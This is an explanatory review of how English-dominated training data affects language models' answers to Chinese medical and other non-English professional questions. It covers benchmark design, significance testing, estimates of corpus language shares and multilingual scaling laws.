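# Language imbalance in training data and how well language models answer non-English professional questions, especially Chinese medical ones

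## What is language imbalance, and how is its effect measured?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of writing, most of it in English. Language imbalance is the difference in how much of that writing is in each language. People ask these models questions in many languages, including questions they would once have taken to a doctor or a lawyer. The concern is that someone who asks a medical question in Chinese will get a less accurate or shallower answer than someone who asks it in English.

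A language model first learns from a body of text called the pre-training corpus, before its developers tune it to follow instructions. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In Chinese, a token is often a single character or a short string of characters. During pre-training, the model repeatedly receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output, to make the token that actually comes next in the text slightly more probable. Any facts the model learns in pre-training come from this process. For example, if a Chinese radiotherapy textbook gives a dose for a certain tumour, some information about the dose can end up in the parameters because it helps the model predict that sentence.

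Language imbalance can harm a model's answers in two ways, which need different remedies. A model trained on too little Chinese text may handle the language badly, misreading a question or failing to state in Chinese a fact that it readily states in English. Or it may handle Chinese well but lack knowledge recorded mainly in Chinese, such as national treatment guidelines.

### Scores from multiple-choice tests

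Most of the measurements come from multiple-choice examinations. Researchers give a model questions with four or five lettered options and count how often it picks the right letter. Guessing scores 25% on average with four options and 20% with five. A model that can answer half the questions on a five-option test and guesses the rest will score about 60%, the pass mark of the Chinese National Medical Licensing Examination (CNMLE). Guessing also narrows the gaps between models, so a ten-point difference in knowledge becomes an eight-point difference in score on a five-option test.

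Even extracting the answer letter from a model's reply takes some care. In *TCMQA*, a test of 38,279 questions from licensing examinations in traditional Chinese medicine, Huang, Lin and Lin (2026) recorded both the letter in each model's written reply and the letter from A to E to which the model gave the highest probability as its first token. A model that ignores the requested format can fail on the first measure and pass on the second, so a difference between them reveals a formatting failure that would otherwise be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. Such failures also occurred in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (Lin, Liu and Li, 2026), which gave nine models a set of Chinese questions. GPT-5.4-mini returned a usable letter only 82.5% of the time, because it sometimes began to reason before naming an option.

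Seeing the answer options helps a model considerably on multiple-choice questions. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) gave twelve models English-language medical questions without the options and had a separate model grade the free-text answers. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them. A multiple-choice score is therefore rather weak evidence of how well a model would answer a patient who supplies no options.

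### The language gap and the local-knowledge gap

The language gap is the difference in a model's score when the same questions are in two languages. For example, *Performance benchmarking of LLMs on Chinese national medical licensing education* (Tang, Chen and Wang, 2026) tests models with a question about the main damage that ultraviolet rays do to DNA. The answer is thymine dimers in either language. If a model chooses thymine dimers in English but another option in Chinese, it has the fact but has failed to use it in Chinese. A single error of this kind could be an accident, so the gap is measured over several hundred questions, in percentage points.

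A local-knowledge gap is the score a model loses on questions, in any language, whose answers depend on one country's guidelines, statistics, law or practice. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026) report a clear case from a Chinese radiation oncology exam in *Knowledge localization is associated with higher performance of domestic large language models*. In the answer key, head and neck tumours make up 5–10% of all cancers, which reflects China's higher incidence of cancers such as nasopharyngeal carcinoma. GPT-5 answered "under 5%" and cited American statistics. That answer is correct for the United States, but it would not match the key even if the question were translated perfectly.

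### Three ways to set up the comparison

The most direct way to measure a language gap is a parallel test, which uses translation to ask the same questions in several languages. Tang and colleagues translated 198 questions from CNMLE preparation material into English and gave both versions to six models. *HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) translated 1,000 English items into eight other languages, and two medical experts reviewed every translated item. Because the model and the medical content stay the same, a difference in score must come from the language of the question, the translation or chance.

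This design cannot detect knowledge missing in both languages. If a model never saw the Chinese figure for head and neck tumours in training, it fails the question in both languages, and its language gap on that question is zero. The design also cannot show whether a gap comes from scarce Chinese text in pre-training or from something else, such as later tuning on mostly English examples. Comparing many languages to see whether the gap grows as text becomes scarcer helps, but researchers usually have to estimate the scarcity from sources other than the models' training data. *HealMed*, for instance, groups languages by the digital text and labelled data that exist in each language rather than by the corpus of any model tested.

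Examiners write a native test in the language and country where they use it. It needs no translation and covers local practice, so it is a natural way to look for missing local knowledge. Huang and colleagues gave their native Chinese test to 29 models from nine families. Gemma-3-12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, scored 39.6%, while Qwen2-1.5B, a model one-eighth the size from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 60.8%. Larger models did better within a family, but size explained little of the difference between families. Huang and colleagues call the composition of the pre-training corpus "the most plausible explanation".

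That is a reasonable inference from the models' origin, but the experiment did not vary the training text, and Alibaba's models also differ from Google's in tuning and construction. Nor does the test separate weak Chinese from missing medical knowledge, since a model can fail a Chinese question about herbs because it reads Chinese poorly or because it has learned little about herbs. The Qwen2.5 models also scored below the older Qwen2 models at all three sizes where both exist, so something besides national origin affects the scores.

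**Model origin by question language.** Zhou and colleagues combined the two approaches. They tested two Chinese models (Qwen 3 Max and DeepSeek V3.2) and two non-Chinese models (GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) on 562 Chinese questions, then on an English version that one senior oncologist translated and another checked. If a non-Chinese model does badly because the questions are in Chinese, it should score higher in English. If it lacks Chinese medical knowledge, it should score low in both languages, and the Chinese models should keep their lead in English. GPT-5's score barely changed, from 75.1% in Chinese to 76.2% in English.

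This design is the most informative of them for separating language from local knowledge, but it does not examine the training data directly. The companies do not disclose that data, and Zhou and colleagues accept that a model's origin is only a proxy for it. Their prompts also told the models to answer by Chinese standards, so a wrong answer could come from failing to follow that instruction. The study also tested only four models. The two non-Chinese models differed by 7.5 points in Chinese, which is more than the 6.9 points between the averages of the two groups. Several hundred questions are enough to estimate these four models' scores fairly well, but the results are much weaker evidence about Chinese and non-Chinese models in general.

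### When is a gap more than chance?

Any finite set of questions will favour one language slightly by chance. Suppose a model answers 200 questions in both English and Chinese. It gets 150 right in both languages, 20 only in English, 10 only in Chinese, and 20 in neither. It scores 85% in English and 80% in Chinese, a language gap of five points.

The standard test for such paired results is McNemar's test, and it uses only the 30 questions on which the two versions disagree. As *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, pairs with the same outcome carry no information about a difference. If the model were equally good in both languages, the 30 disagreements should split roughly evenly. With *b* questions correct only in English and *c* correct only in Chinese, the statistic is

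(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (20 − 10)² / (20 + 10) = 100 / 30 = 3.33.

The corresponding p-value is about 0.07, meaning that if there were no true gap, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. A common correction for small counts subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, which gives a test statistic of 2.7 and a p-value of about 0.10. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so the difference between the languages in this study would not be significant.

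Now let the same model, with the same rates of success, answer 600 questions.

| | 200 questions | 600 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct only in English | 20 | 60 |
| Correct only in Chinese | 10 | 30 |
| Language gap | 5 points | 5 points |
| McNemar statistic | 3.33 | 10 |
| p-value | about 0.07 | about 0.002 |
| 95% confidence interval for the gap | −0.3 to 10.3 points | 1.9 to 8.1 points |

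Adding questions to a test can make the same gap between English and Chinese scores statistically significant, even though the model is no worse at Chinese than before. The confidence interval, roughly the range of true gaps compatible with the data, shows this more clearly than the p-value. With 200 questions, the interval includes both zero and a gap of ten points, which would matter in medicine.

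The statistical power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference that really exists. The usual minimum is 80%. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) found in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that underpowered comparisons are common in research on language technology. By the standard approximation, a study of 200 questions would detect the gap in this example about 45% of the time, and reaching 80% would take about 470 questions.

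The study by Tang and colleagues is close to this size and found no significant effect of language (P = 0.56). Yet converting its percentages for GPT-4o back into counts gives 161 of 198 correct in Chinese and 170 in English, a gap of 4.5 percentage points. On plain knowledge questions alone, GPT-4o scored 88.2% in Chinese and 97.4% in English. The analysis compared average scores across the six models, so gaps in opposite directions could cancel out. For example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did better in Chinese on questions with shared answer options, scoring 95.0% compared with 88.3% in English. A finding of "no significant difference" in a study like this is therefore weak evidence that there is no gap, especially for any single model.

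Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing differences question by question when two sets of results share the same questions. In the example with 200 questions, treating the English and Chinese scores as unrelated would widen the margin of error from about 5 points to more than 7. Miller also warns that treating 250 problems in ten languages as 2,500 independent questions understates the error, because a hard problem tends to be hard in all ten. For one such set of school mathematics problems, accounting for this nearly doubled the standard error, from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

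### Ceilings, leaked questions and the direction of translation

Easy questions can hide a language gap even in a large sample. When a model answers nearly everything correctly in both languages, few questions remain on which its results can differ. This is called the ceiling effect, and it now affects some of the most popular medical tests. The four leading models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's comparison all scored 94–95% on questions in the style of the United States licensing examination, too close together to rank. Across four tests, all twelve models in the main comparison answered the same 47% of questions correctly. When the questions were made harder by removing the answer options, the lead of larger models over smaller ones from the same company grew from 10.1 points to 13.4. Language gaps may well widen in the same way, although these questions were all in English.

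Leakage, or contamination, is the presence of test questions in a model's training text. Companies gather much of their pre-training text by crawling the web, where many tests are public. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) examined seven popular multilingual tests and seven models, and found signs of leakage in almost every combination. One check is to give a model half of a test item and compare its continuation with the real one. In *MedFact* (2025), a test built on Chinese medical texts, this check found almost no overlap. But leaked questions in one language can also raise scores in another. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024), Yao, Zhuang and colleagues trained models on translated test questions, which raised their scores on the originals, and the usual checks for matching text did not detect this. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through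 Translation* (2026), training on Arabic translations of test questions also improved the English scores of all four models.

Leakage can widen the measured gap between languages if the test questions leak only in English, or narrow it if the leak carries over into Chinese. On tests originally written in Chinese, leakage probably favours Chinese models, because their training data is more likely to contain Chinese practice papers. Huang and colleagues took part of their test from a web archive of past examinations. Qwen2-7B scored 87.3% on the 616 questions that all three practitioners answered wrongly, slightly above its average. They conclude that models and practitioners have difficulty with different things. Having seen the answers in training would produce the same pattern, but weak models show it too, so the pattern alone is little evidence of leakage.

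The direction of translation matters because translated text differs slightly from text originally written in the language. Linguists call this difference translationese, and *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a fingerprint of the translation process. Zhang and Toral (2019), in *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets*, showed that test sets made of such text inflated the scores of translation systems and sometimes changed their ranking. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, linked outright translation errors to accuracy drops of about 6–8 points on tests in European languages. For example, one French translation of a question about morals rendered "wrong" as *faux*, which means factually false.

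When a test is written in English first, these translation defects are in the Chinese version and make the model's Chinese look worse than it is. When a test is written in Chinese first, such as those by Tang and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues, the defects are in the English version and can hide an English advantage. Expert revision reduces the problem, but the size of its effect on scores is a reason for caution. In *HealMed*, revision raised scores for some combinations of language and dataset and lowered them for others, with an average shift of 5.8 points in Zulu.

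The direction of translation also tends to determine whose knowledge the questions cover. Lin and colleagues compared a general-knowledge test translated from English into Chinese with questions from regional Chinese examinations. GPT-4o scored 78% on both. Alibaba's Qwen-Max scored 73% on the translated test and 85% on the exam questions, so GPT-4o led on the first and Qwen-Max on the second. DeepSeek's model also did better on the exam questions, but a third Chinese model, GLM-4.5, did not. The two tests also differ in subject and difficulty, so the reversal cannot be attributed to translation alone.

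*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026), a study of five Nordic and Baltic languages, gives some guidance on when a translated test is good enough. It ranked 29 models on translated general-knowledge questions and on native tests. The rankings agreed closely (0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement) for Swedish university-entrance and professional licensing questions, including those for physicians, but much less (0.51) for facts about Sweden. For the Swedish facts, the translated test added no significant information beyond a model's size and its Swedish reading ability. The facts test was also the only native test without answer options, so its format may explain part of the difference.

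## How much of the training text is English, and how much is Chinese?

Few developers publish the share of each language in their pre-training corpora, and the best-known exact figures are old. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) lists some of them in an appendix. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was trained on a corpus that was 92.65% English and 0.10% Chinese. For Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, the shares were 89.70% and 0.13%. GPT-3's corpus had more than 900 times as much English as Chinese, and Llama 2's had about 690 times as much.

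Chinese developers have used much more Chinese text, though still less than English. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 research models at the company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University on a corpus with four parts English to one part Chinese (*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, 2024).

Developers have disclosed less about the training data of newer models. Alibaba has said that Qwen3, from 2025, was trained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, but it gave no full breakdown. For Qwen3.8, from August 2026, it has not published even the total (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026, *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*). Wen-Yi, Jo and colleagues (2024) found little more detail from other Chinese developers when they reviewed the documentation of six Chinese models for *How Chinese are Chinese Language Models?* InternLM2's developers reported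 that Chinese and English web pages together made up 86.46% of the data. The developers of Yi and DeepSeek named the same two languages without giving proportions, and Baichuan2's developers did not name the languages.

### How outsiders estimate the shares

One way to estimate the mix is to generate text from a model without a prompt and count the languages that appear. A model that had learned its training task perfectly would start a text in Chinese exactly as often as its training documents do. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, gave each model only the marker that opens a document, then generated 1,000 tokens, drawing each at random according to the model's probabilities. They repeated this 100,000 times per model and identified the language of each sequence with a program called fastText. If 2,600 of the 100,000 sequences are Chinese, the estimated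 Chinese share is 2.6%.

To check the method, Takase and Honda compared their estimates for Llama 2 with the shares that Meta had published. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which measures how often two lists put a pair of languages in the same order. It is 1 when all pairs agree and 0 when half of them do. The correlation was 0.77 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 0.80 for the 13-billion-parameter version, so roughly nine pairs in ten were in the same order. New random draws from the larger version gave 0.70 and 0.71. For three models whose training text is public, the correlations were between 0.61 and 0.71.

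This is decent evidence that the method ranks languages correctly, but weak evidence that it measures their shares accurately. An estimate of 60% English would have produced the same correlation as one of 90% if the order of the languages had stayed the same. Computer code probably inflates the English share, because the method assigns every sequence to a human language and code uses mostly English words. The method also works less well on tuned models, with correlations of only about 0.6 for the tuned versions of Llama 2. That rules out most closed models, which companies offer only in tuned form.

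Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, worked from the tokenizer instead, the software that cuts text into tokens. Companies often publish it even for closed models, so that customers can estimate what a query will cost. Most developers build their tokenizers by a procedure called byte-pair encoding:

1. Start with single bytes, the smallest units in which computers store text. A Chinese character usually takes three.
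2. Find the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a body of sample text, and merge it into a new token.
3. Count again, merge the next most frequent pair, and repeat this many thousands of times.

The order of the merges reveals which pairs were most common, and this depends on the mix of languages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sample is part English and part Chinese, and that *a* is the English share. The pair "th" occurs 300 times per megabyte of English, and a certain Chinese pair occurs 900 times per megabyte of Chinese. Neither occurs in the other language. If the tokenizer merged "th" first, then

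300*a* ≥ 900(1 − *a*),

so English made up at least 75% of the sample. If the tokenizer then merged the Chinese pair before another English pair that occurs 200 times per megabyte, 900(1 − *a*) ≥ 200*a*, so English made up at most 82%. A real merge list yields an enormous number of such inequalities. Hayase and colleagues count the pairs in sample texts for each language and let a program find the shares that violate the inequalities least.

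The researchers tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures of ten languages, and the typical error was about 0.015 percentage points. It rose to about 1.7 points when they counted pairs in Wikipedia articles but had trained the tokenizer on general web pages. The typical error was about 0.9 points for tokenizers that start from characters rather than bytes, including those of Gemma and the first Llama models. Chinese is especially hard to measure with these character-based tokenizers because its text is spread over thousands of characters. Its merges therefore come late in the list, and the method can underestimate its share.

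More fundamentally, the merge list reflects the text used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model. For GPT-4o's tokenizer, Hayase and colleagues infer that 39% of the text was non-English but only 0.8% was Chinese, the same share as Georgian, a language with about four million speakers. Either OpenAI chose the tokenizer's sample to cover many scripts, or the method misses some of the Chinese. Either way, 0.8% is a poor guide to how much Chinese GPT-4o was trained on.

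Researchers can also examine an open model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. Training adjusts a token's embedding when the token occurs, so the embedding's length, or norm, gives some indication of how often the token occurred. Zhang and colleagues examined the 256 single-byte tokens in four recent open models. Thirteen of these bytes can never occur in valid text, and their embeddings showed no sign of training in any of the models. For the bytes that make up characters outside the basic English set, the norms in Qwen3.8-27B implied a frequency within a factor of four of an estimate from public text. In two of the other models, the implied frequency was 50 to 60 times too low, because the embeddings of very common tokens become shorter again.

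This method cannot measure language shares, because it gives only an order of magnitude for single tokens and its calibration already assumes a language mix (40% English and 25% Chinese in the basic version). It does show that Qwen3.8 has no token for some rarer characters, such as 腓 in the word for the fibula, and has to assemble them from bytes. Such bytes make up only 0.44% of the tokens in Chinese web text, so the missing tokens can hardly explain a general weakness in Chinese.

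### The estimated shares

The table gives Takase and Honda's estimates, in per cent. The Llama 2 row contains Meta's own figures. The last row describes a sample from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies web pages and shares them for free. LLM-jp-3 and Sarashina2.2 are Japanese models.

| | English | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (reported) | 89.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.3 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
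| Gemma 3 | 74.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 77.7 | 16.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3 | 73.4 | 22.8 | 0.4 |
| LLM-jp-3 | 63.4 | 0.1 | 36.4 |
| Sarashina2.2 | 73.7 | 2.0 | 21.3 |
| Common Crawl | 43.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |

English is the main language in every model's training text, including the Chinese models'. Qwen3 has about three times as much English as Chinese, close to the ratio in Du and colleagues' corpus. Chinese and American models differ most in their share of Chinese, which is almost nine times as high for Qwen3 as for Llama 3.1. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and developers may have changed the mix since. The estimates also come from small versions, with 1.8 to 8 billion parameters, on the assumption that larger versions had the same mix.

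A small share of a large training set can still be a lot of text. Takase and Honda estimate how much Japanese text each model was trained on by multiplying the estimated share of Japanese by the total number of training tokens. The same calculation for Chinese gives about 0.4 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1, which is more than the 0.3 trillion tokens GPT-3 was trained on in all languages combined. For Qwen3, it gives about 8 trillion.

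Two further results fit these estimates. On translated school mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B scored 95.6% in English and 89.6% in Chinese, a gap of 6 points. Gemma-3-27B, a model of similar size with much less Chinese in its training data, scored 96.0% and 84.8%, a gap of about 11 points. Takase and Honda also told models which language to reason in. Averaged over eleven question languages, Gemma did better when it reasoned in English than in Chinese (88.1% against 84.8%), while Qwen2.5-32B did better in Chinese (78.1% against 74.8%). Qwen3 did slightly better in English, so this is supporting evidence at most.

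### Does training in other languages help with local knowledge?

Takase and Honda then studied how the amount of training text in one language affects a model, using Japanese as their example. They compared models trained on a lot of Japanese from the start with models that had gone through continual pre-training, in which developers take an existing model and train it further on new text. They tested all the models in Japanese on translated mathematics and general-knowledge questions, which don't depend much on any country, and on questions that require knowledge of Japan. They measured training compute by multiplying a model's number of parameters by its number of training tokens.

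Scores on the translated questions rose with the logarithm of the total training compute, whatever the language of the text, while scores on the questions about Japan tracked only the compute used to train on Japanese text.

Their tables include, for example, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Sarashina2.2-3B. Qwen has about ten times as many parameters and took roughly 17 times as much compute to train. But it was trained on about 144 billion Japanese tokens, compared with about 2.3 trillion for Sarashina, so its Japanese training took about a third less compute. On general-knowledge questions translated into Japanese, Qwen scored 61.2% and Sarashina 30.2%. Sarashina scored higher on JAQKET, a Japanese quiz (68.2% to 49.9%), and on another set of questions about Japan (52.0% to 26.8%). Qwen was slightly ahead on a third set, 84.3% to 81.9%.

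Continual pre-training gave similar results. Training Llama 3.1 on another 210 billion Japanese tokens raised its score on JAQKET from 27.5% to 65.5%, but its score on mathematics in Japanese rose only from 53.2% to 60.0%. Takase and Honda conclude that the gain in local knowledge was about what the same amount of Japanese training would have produced in a model trained from scratch.

The evidence has some weaknesses. The fitted lines explain only about 60% of the variation in scores, the models differ in many ways besides their Japanese text, the amounts of Japanese partly depend on the sampling method, and none of the models has more than 32 billion parameters. Still, the pattern matters for Chinese medicine because it separates the two causes of a bad answer. If it holds there too, a model trained on more English would get better at reasoning through a case described in Chinese, but would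 learn little about China's own guidelines and statistics.

### How much of the web is Chinese?

Most pre-training text comes from the web, so the language shares in a corpus might be similar to those of the web. Estimates of the Chinese share of the web range from about 1% to 19%. The lowest is from W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), and the highest is from *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) by OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet.

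| | What is counted | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| W3Techs | websites | 49.5% | 1.3% |
| Takase and Honda's Common Crawl sample | pages of more than 1,000 characters | 43.0% | 4.1% |
| OBDILCI, most visited sites | web pages on a million sites | 21.8% | 2.8% |
| OBDILCI, whole web | web pages | 20.1% | 19.0% |

W3Techs and OBDILCI disagree partly because they count different things. W3Techs counts sites, so a platform with millions of Chinese pages counts the same as a restaurant's site. Its percentages add up to almost exactly 100, which suggests that it assigns each site a single language. OBDILCI finds that websites have 1.6 language versions on average, and that the million most visited sites have three. W3Techs may therefore count a company's site in English, Chinese and German only as English, while OBDILCI would also count the Chinese and German pages. This probably explains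 much of the gap between W3Techs' estimate of the English share, about 50%, and OBDILCI's, about 20%.

The choice of sites matters even more for Chinese. OBDILCI's own figure falls from 19.0% for the whole web to 2.8% for the most visited sites. OBDILCI attributes such differences to the lists of popular sites, which over-represent the main European languages because of where their traffic data comes from. But its figures combine measurements and estimates, so its finding that English and Chinese have nearly equal shares is less certain than the two decimal places on its website suggest.

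Common Crawl can copy only public pages that its software finds. Much Chinese writing, including health articles by hospitals, appears inside apps such as WeChat, which general crawlers mostly cannot reach. Takase and Honda's sample may also understate the amount of Chinese because it leaves out pages with 1,000 characters or fewer. Chinese needs far fewer characters than English to say the same thing, so this rule removes a larger share of Chinese pages than of English ones.

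Common Crawl's 4% is more relevant to model developers than OBDILCI's 19%, because they can train only on text they can collect. Chinese makes up a somewhat smaller share of the training text for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 than of Common Crawl, while its share for Qwen3 is more than five times Common Crawl's. Other languages are far more underrepresented. Russian, for example, makes up 9.8% of the Common Crawl sample but an estimated 0.4% of Llama 3.1's corpus. English therefore predominates in these models largely because of what developers select and add, and only partly because of what the web contains.

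### Spam in Chinese web text

The Chinese text that crawlers do reach contains a lot of spam. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked at the tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary that are longer than two Chinese characters. Of more than 1,600 such tokens, a panel of experts classed 46.6% as polluted, mostly phrases from gambling and pornography websites. The share was 1.0% in the vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.2% in DeepSeek's. OpenAI also used GPT-4o's vocabulary for later models, including GPT-5.

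A modest amount of spam can fill much of the list of long Chinese tokens, because spam repeats the same phrase word for word and byte-pair encoding turns frequent phrases into tokens. The list therefore doesn't show that almost half of OpenAI's Chinese text was spam. On one Chinese news page, the name of a lottery game appeared 67 times above and below an otherwise normal article. In mC4, a public collection of web text in many languages, 2.14% of the Chinese content was polluted. The same researchers estimated 3.13% from tokens alone, which is close enough to be useful, but nobody outside OpenAI can check their estimates for GPT-4o.

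The spam measurably affects the models. GPT-4o correctly explained 88.0% of normal long Chinese tokens but only 43.7% of the polluted ones, which it often could not even repeat. This is unlikely to matter for medical questions, which would rarely contain the name of a gambling site. False health claims in Chinese web text would be a more serious concern for medicine, but a count of gambling and pornography phrases does not measure them.

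### The language of the medical literature

The share of Chinese text in a corpus does not measure how much medical knowledge from China it contains. English is the main language of international medical journals, and Chinese researchers publish in them too, so a model can learn the result of a trial in Shanghai from an English paper. But many of the clinical guidelines, textbooks and exam materials for use within China exist only in Chinese.

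Chinese-language medical journals are available mainly through databases such as CNKI, Wanfang and SinoMed, which generally require a subscription or payment for full articles. A web crawl is therefore likely to collect some titles and abstracts but few complete papers. Wen-Yi and colleagues examined the documentation for six Chinese models. It lists research papers among the sources for three of them but does not specify the papers' language. For one of the three, Yi, Common Crawl supplied 80% of the data, and encyclopaedias, books, papers and code made up the rest. Even a model trained on trillions of Chinese tokens may have been trained on few full Chinese medical articles, unless its developer licensed them or used one of the Chinese medical corpora that researchers have built for training.

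## How does the amount of text in a language affect what a model can do in it?

The amount of text in a language depends on both the size of the corpus and the language's share of it. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, so the shares it reported come to about 1.8 trillion tokens of English and 2.6 billion of Chinese. In a corpus as large as Qwen3's, a language with a 5% share would have as much text as English had in Llama 2's.

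### Scaling laws

To find out how much text a model needs, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fit an equation to the results. The usual equation, called a scaling law, is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

*L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text that was not in its training data. It is low when the model gives high probabilities to the tokens that come next. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, since no model can predict writing perfectly. *A* and *B* set how much a shortage of parameters or text raises the loss, and the exponents α and β set how quickly the loss falls as *N* and *D* grow.

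For the largest public study of such laws across languages, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, carried out 774 training runs. Their models had between 10 million and 8 billion parameters, and the training text covered more than 400 languages. For models trained only on Chinese, they found *E* = 1.08, *A* ≈ 3,640, *B* ≈ 31,900 and α = β = 0.46. Putting some round numbers into that equation gives these losses:

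| Parameters | Chinese tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 12.5 billion | 1.99 |
| 4 billion | 12.5 billion | 1.94 |
| 2 billion | 125 billion | 1.52 |
| 2 billion | 1.25 trillion | 1.36 |

When a model is trained on 12.5 billion tokens, doubling its size helps very little, while training it on ten times as much text lowers the loss by 0.47. The next tenfold increase lowers it by only 0.16. More Chinese text would therefore have helped Llama 2, which was trained on 2.6 billion Chinese tokens, much more than it would help a model that already has trillions.

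The last row assumes that new text is available. The corpus in this study had only 125 billion tokens of Chinese, compared with 2.8 trillion of English, and a developer who needs more Chinese than that has to repeat text. Longpre and colleagues count the first pass through the text in full and each later pass for less. If a language has *U* unique tokens, even endless repetition makes them worth at most *U*(1 + 1/λ) tokens, where λ sets how quickly the value of repetition fades. With λ = 1, repetition can add no more than another *U* tokens of new text would. This limit matters for specialised material such as Chinese clinical guidelines, which is in short supply.

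### What is English text worth to a model's Chinese?

So far the equation covers only one language. For models trained on several, Longpre and colleagues replace *D* with an effective amount of text. Leaving out the discount for repetition, it is

*D*(effective) = *D*(target) + Σ τᵢ*D*ᵢ + τ(other)*D*(other).

*D*(target) is the text in the language being measured. Each *D*ᵢ is the text in one of the three languages that most often accompany it in training, and *D*(other) is the text in all remaining languages. The weights τ measure how much a token in another language helps compared with a token in the target language. If an English token helped 5% as much as a Chinese one (an invented figure), Llama 2's English text would be equivalent to about 90 billion Chinese tokens, nearly 35 times the Chinese text it had. On models trained on several languages, the standard equation explained 64% of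 the variation in loss, and the version that includes other languages explained 98%.

Longpre and colleagues also measured how pairs of languages affect each other, using models with 2 billion parameters. One model trains on 42 billion tokens of Chinese. A second trains on equal parts English and Chinese until it predicts Chinese as well as the first does. If the second model needs 84 billion tokens in total, it has used the same amount of Chinese as the first, so the English made no difference and the transfer score is 0. If it needs 100 billion, the score is (84 − 100)/42 = −0.38, so the English interfered.

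Transfer from English to Chinese showed interference. This was not unusual, since the average score was −0.39 for pairs of languages with different scripts and −0.23 for pairs with the same script. English was still among the five most helpful languages for 19 of 30 target languages. The interference with Chinese appeared early in training and changed little with more text, but it was weaker in larger models. Longpre and colleagues measured 80 pairs directly, including English and Chinese, and estimated the rest of the 38-by-38 language matrix.

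These scores describe models with plenty of text in the target language. When such text is scarce, other languages help more. In another experiment, Longpre and colleagues took a model already trained on 420 languages and trained it further on a single one. At 2 billion parameters, it stayed ahead of a model trained from scratch on that language until both had received somewhere between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. (This does not count the first model's earlier training.)

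Guo, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Polyglot Harmony*, built this change into the law itself. They convert a language's actual share of the corpus into an effective share, which includes the help it gets from other languages. With only Chinese and English, their formula becomes

effective share = *r* + α(1 − *r*)(1 − e^(−η*r*)),

where *r* is the Chinese share, α is now the strength of transfer from English to Chinese, and η sets how quickly the benefit levels off as the Chinese share grows. Suppose α is 0.1 and η is 20. A Chinese share of 5% then works like 11%, more than double, but a share of 50% works like only 55%. Guo and colleagues found in over 300 runs that α also falls as the total amount of text grows. For models trained on 16 languages and a trillion tokens, their law explained 94% of the variation in loss. An earlier law that allows for transfer only within a language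 family explained 83%.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyLaw*, concentrated on which languages help which. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. Here it is the average reduction in loss from adding a language, taken over every possible combination of the other languages. Their law is

*L* = (*E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β) × Θ^(−γ).

Here *D* is the total text in all languages. Θ is the sum of each language's share times its transfer weight, and γ sets how strongly the mixture affects the loss. The most helpful language, normally the target itself, has a weight of 1.

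In one experiment, Cao and colleagues kept Chinese at 5% of the text and varied the shares of Japanese and Spanish. The models predicted Chinese better when the corpus contained more Japanese. The family-based law can explain none of this variation, because the three languages belong to different families, while ShapleyLaw explained 93% of it. Cao and colleagues attribute the effect to vocabulary shared by Japanese and Chinese. A corpus dominated by English may therefore help Chinese less than its size suggests.

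Studies differ on whether these transfer effects change with model size. Cao and colleagues measured their weights on models with 50 million parameters and reused them for larger ones, because the weights hardly changed up to 243 million. Longpre and colleagues covered a wider range of sizes and found that interference weakened as models grew. In a direct comparison of recommended mixtures, ShapleyLaw's had a total loss of 24.11 over ten languages, compared with 24.44 for equal shares and 25.35 for the ATLAS mixture. But ShapleyLaw's developers ran that comparison on small models and did not include the law of Guo and colleagues.

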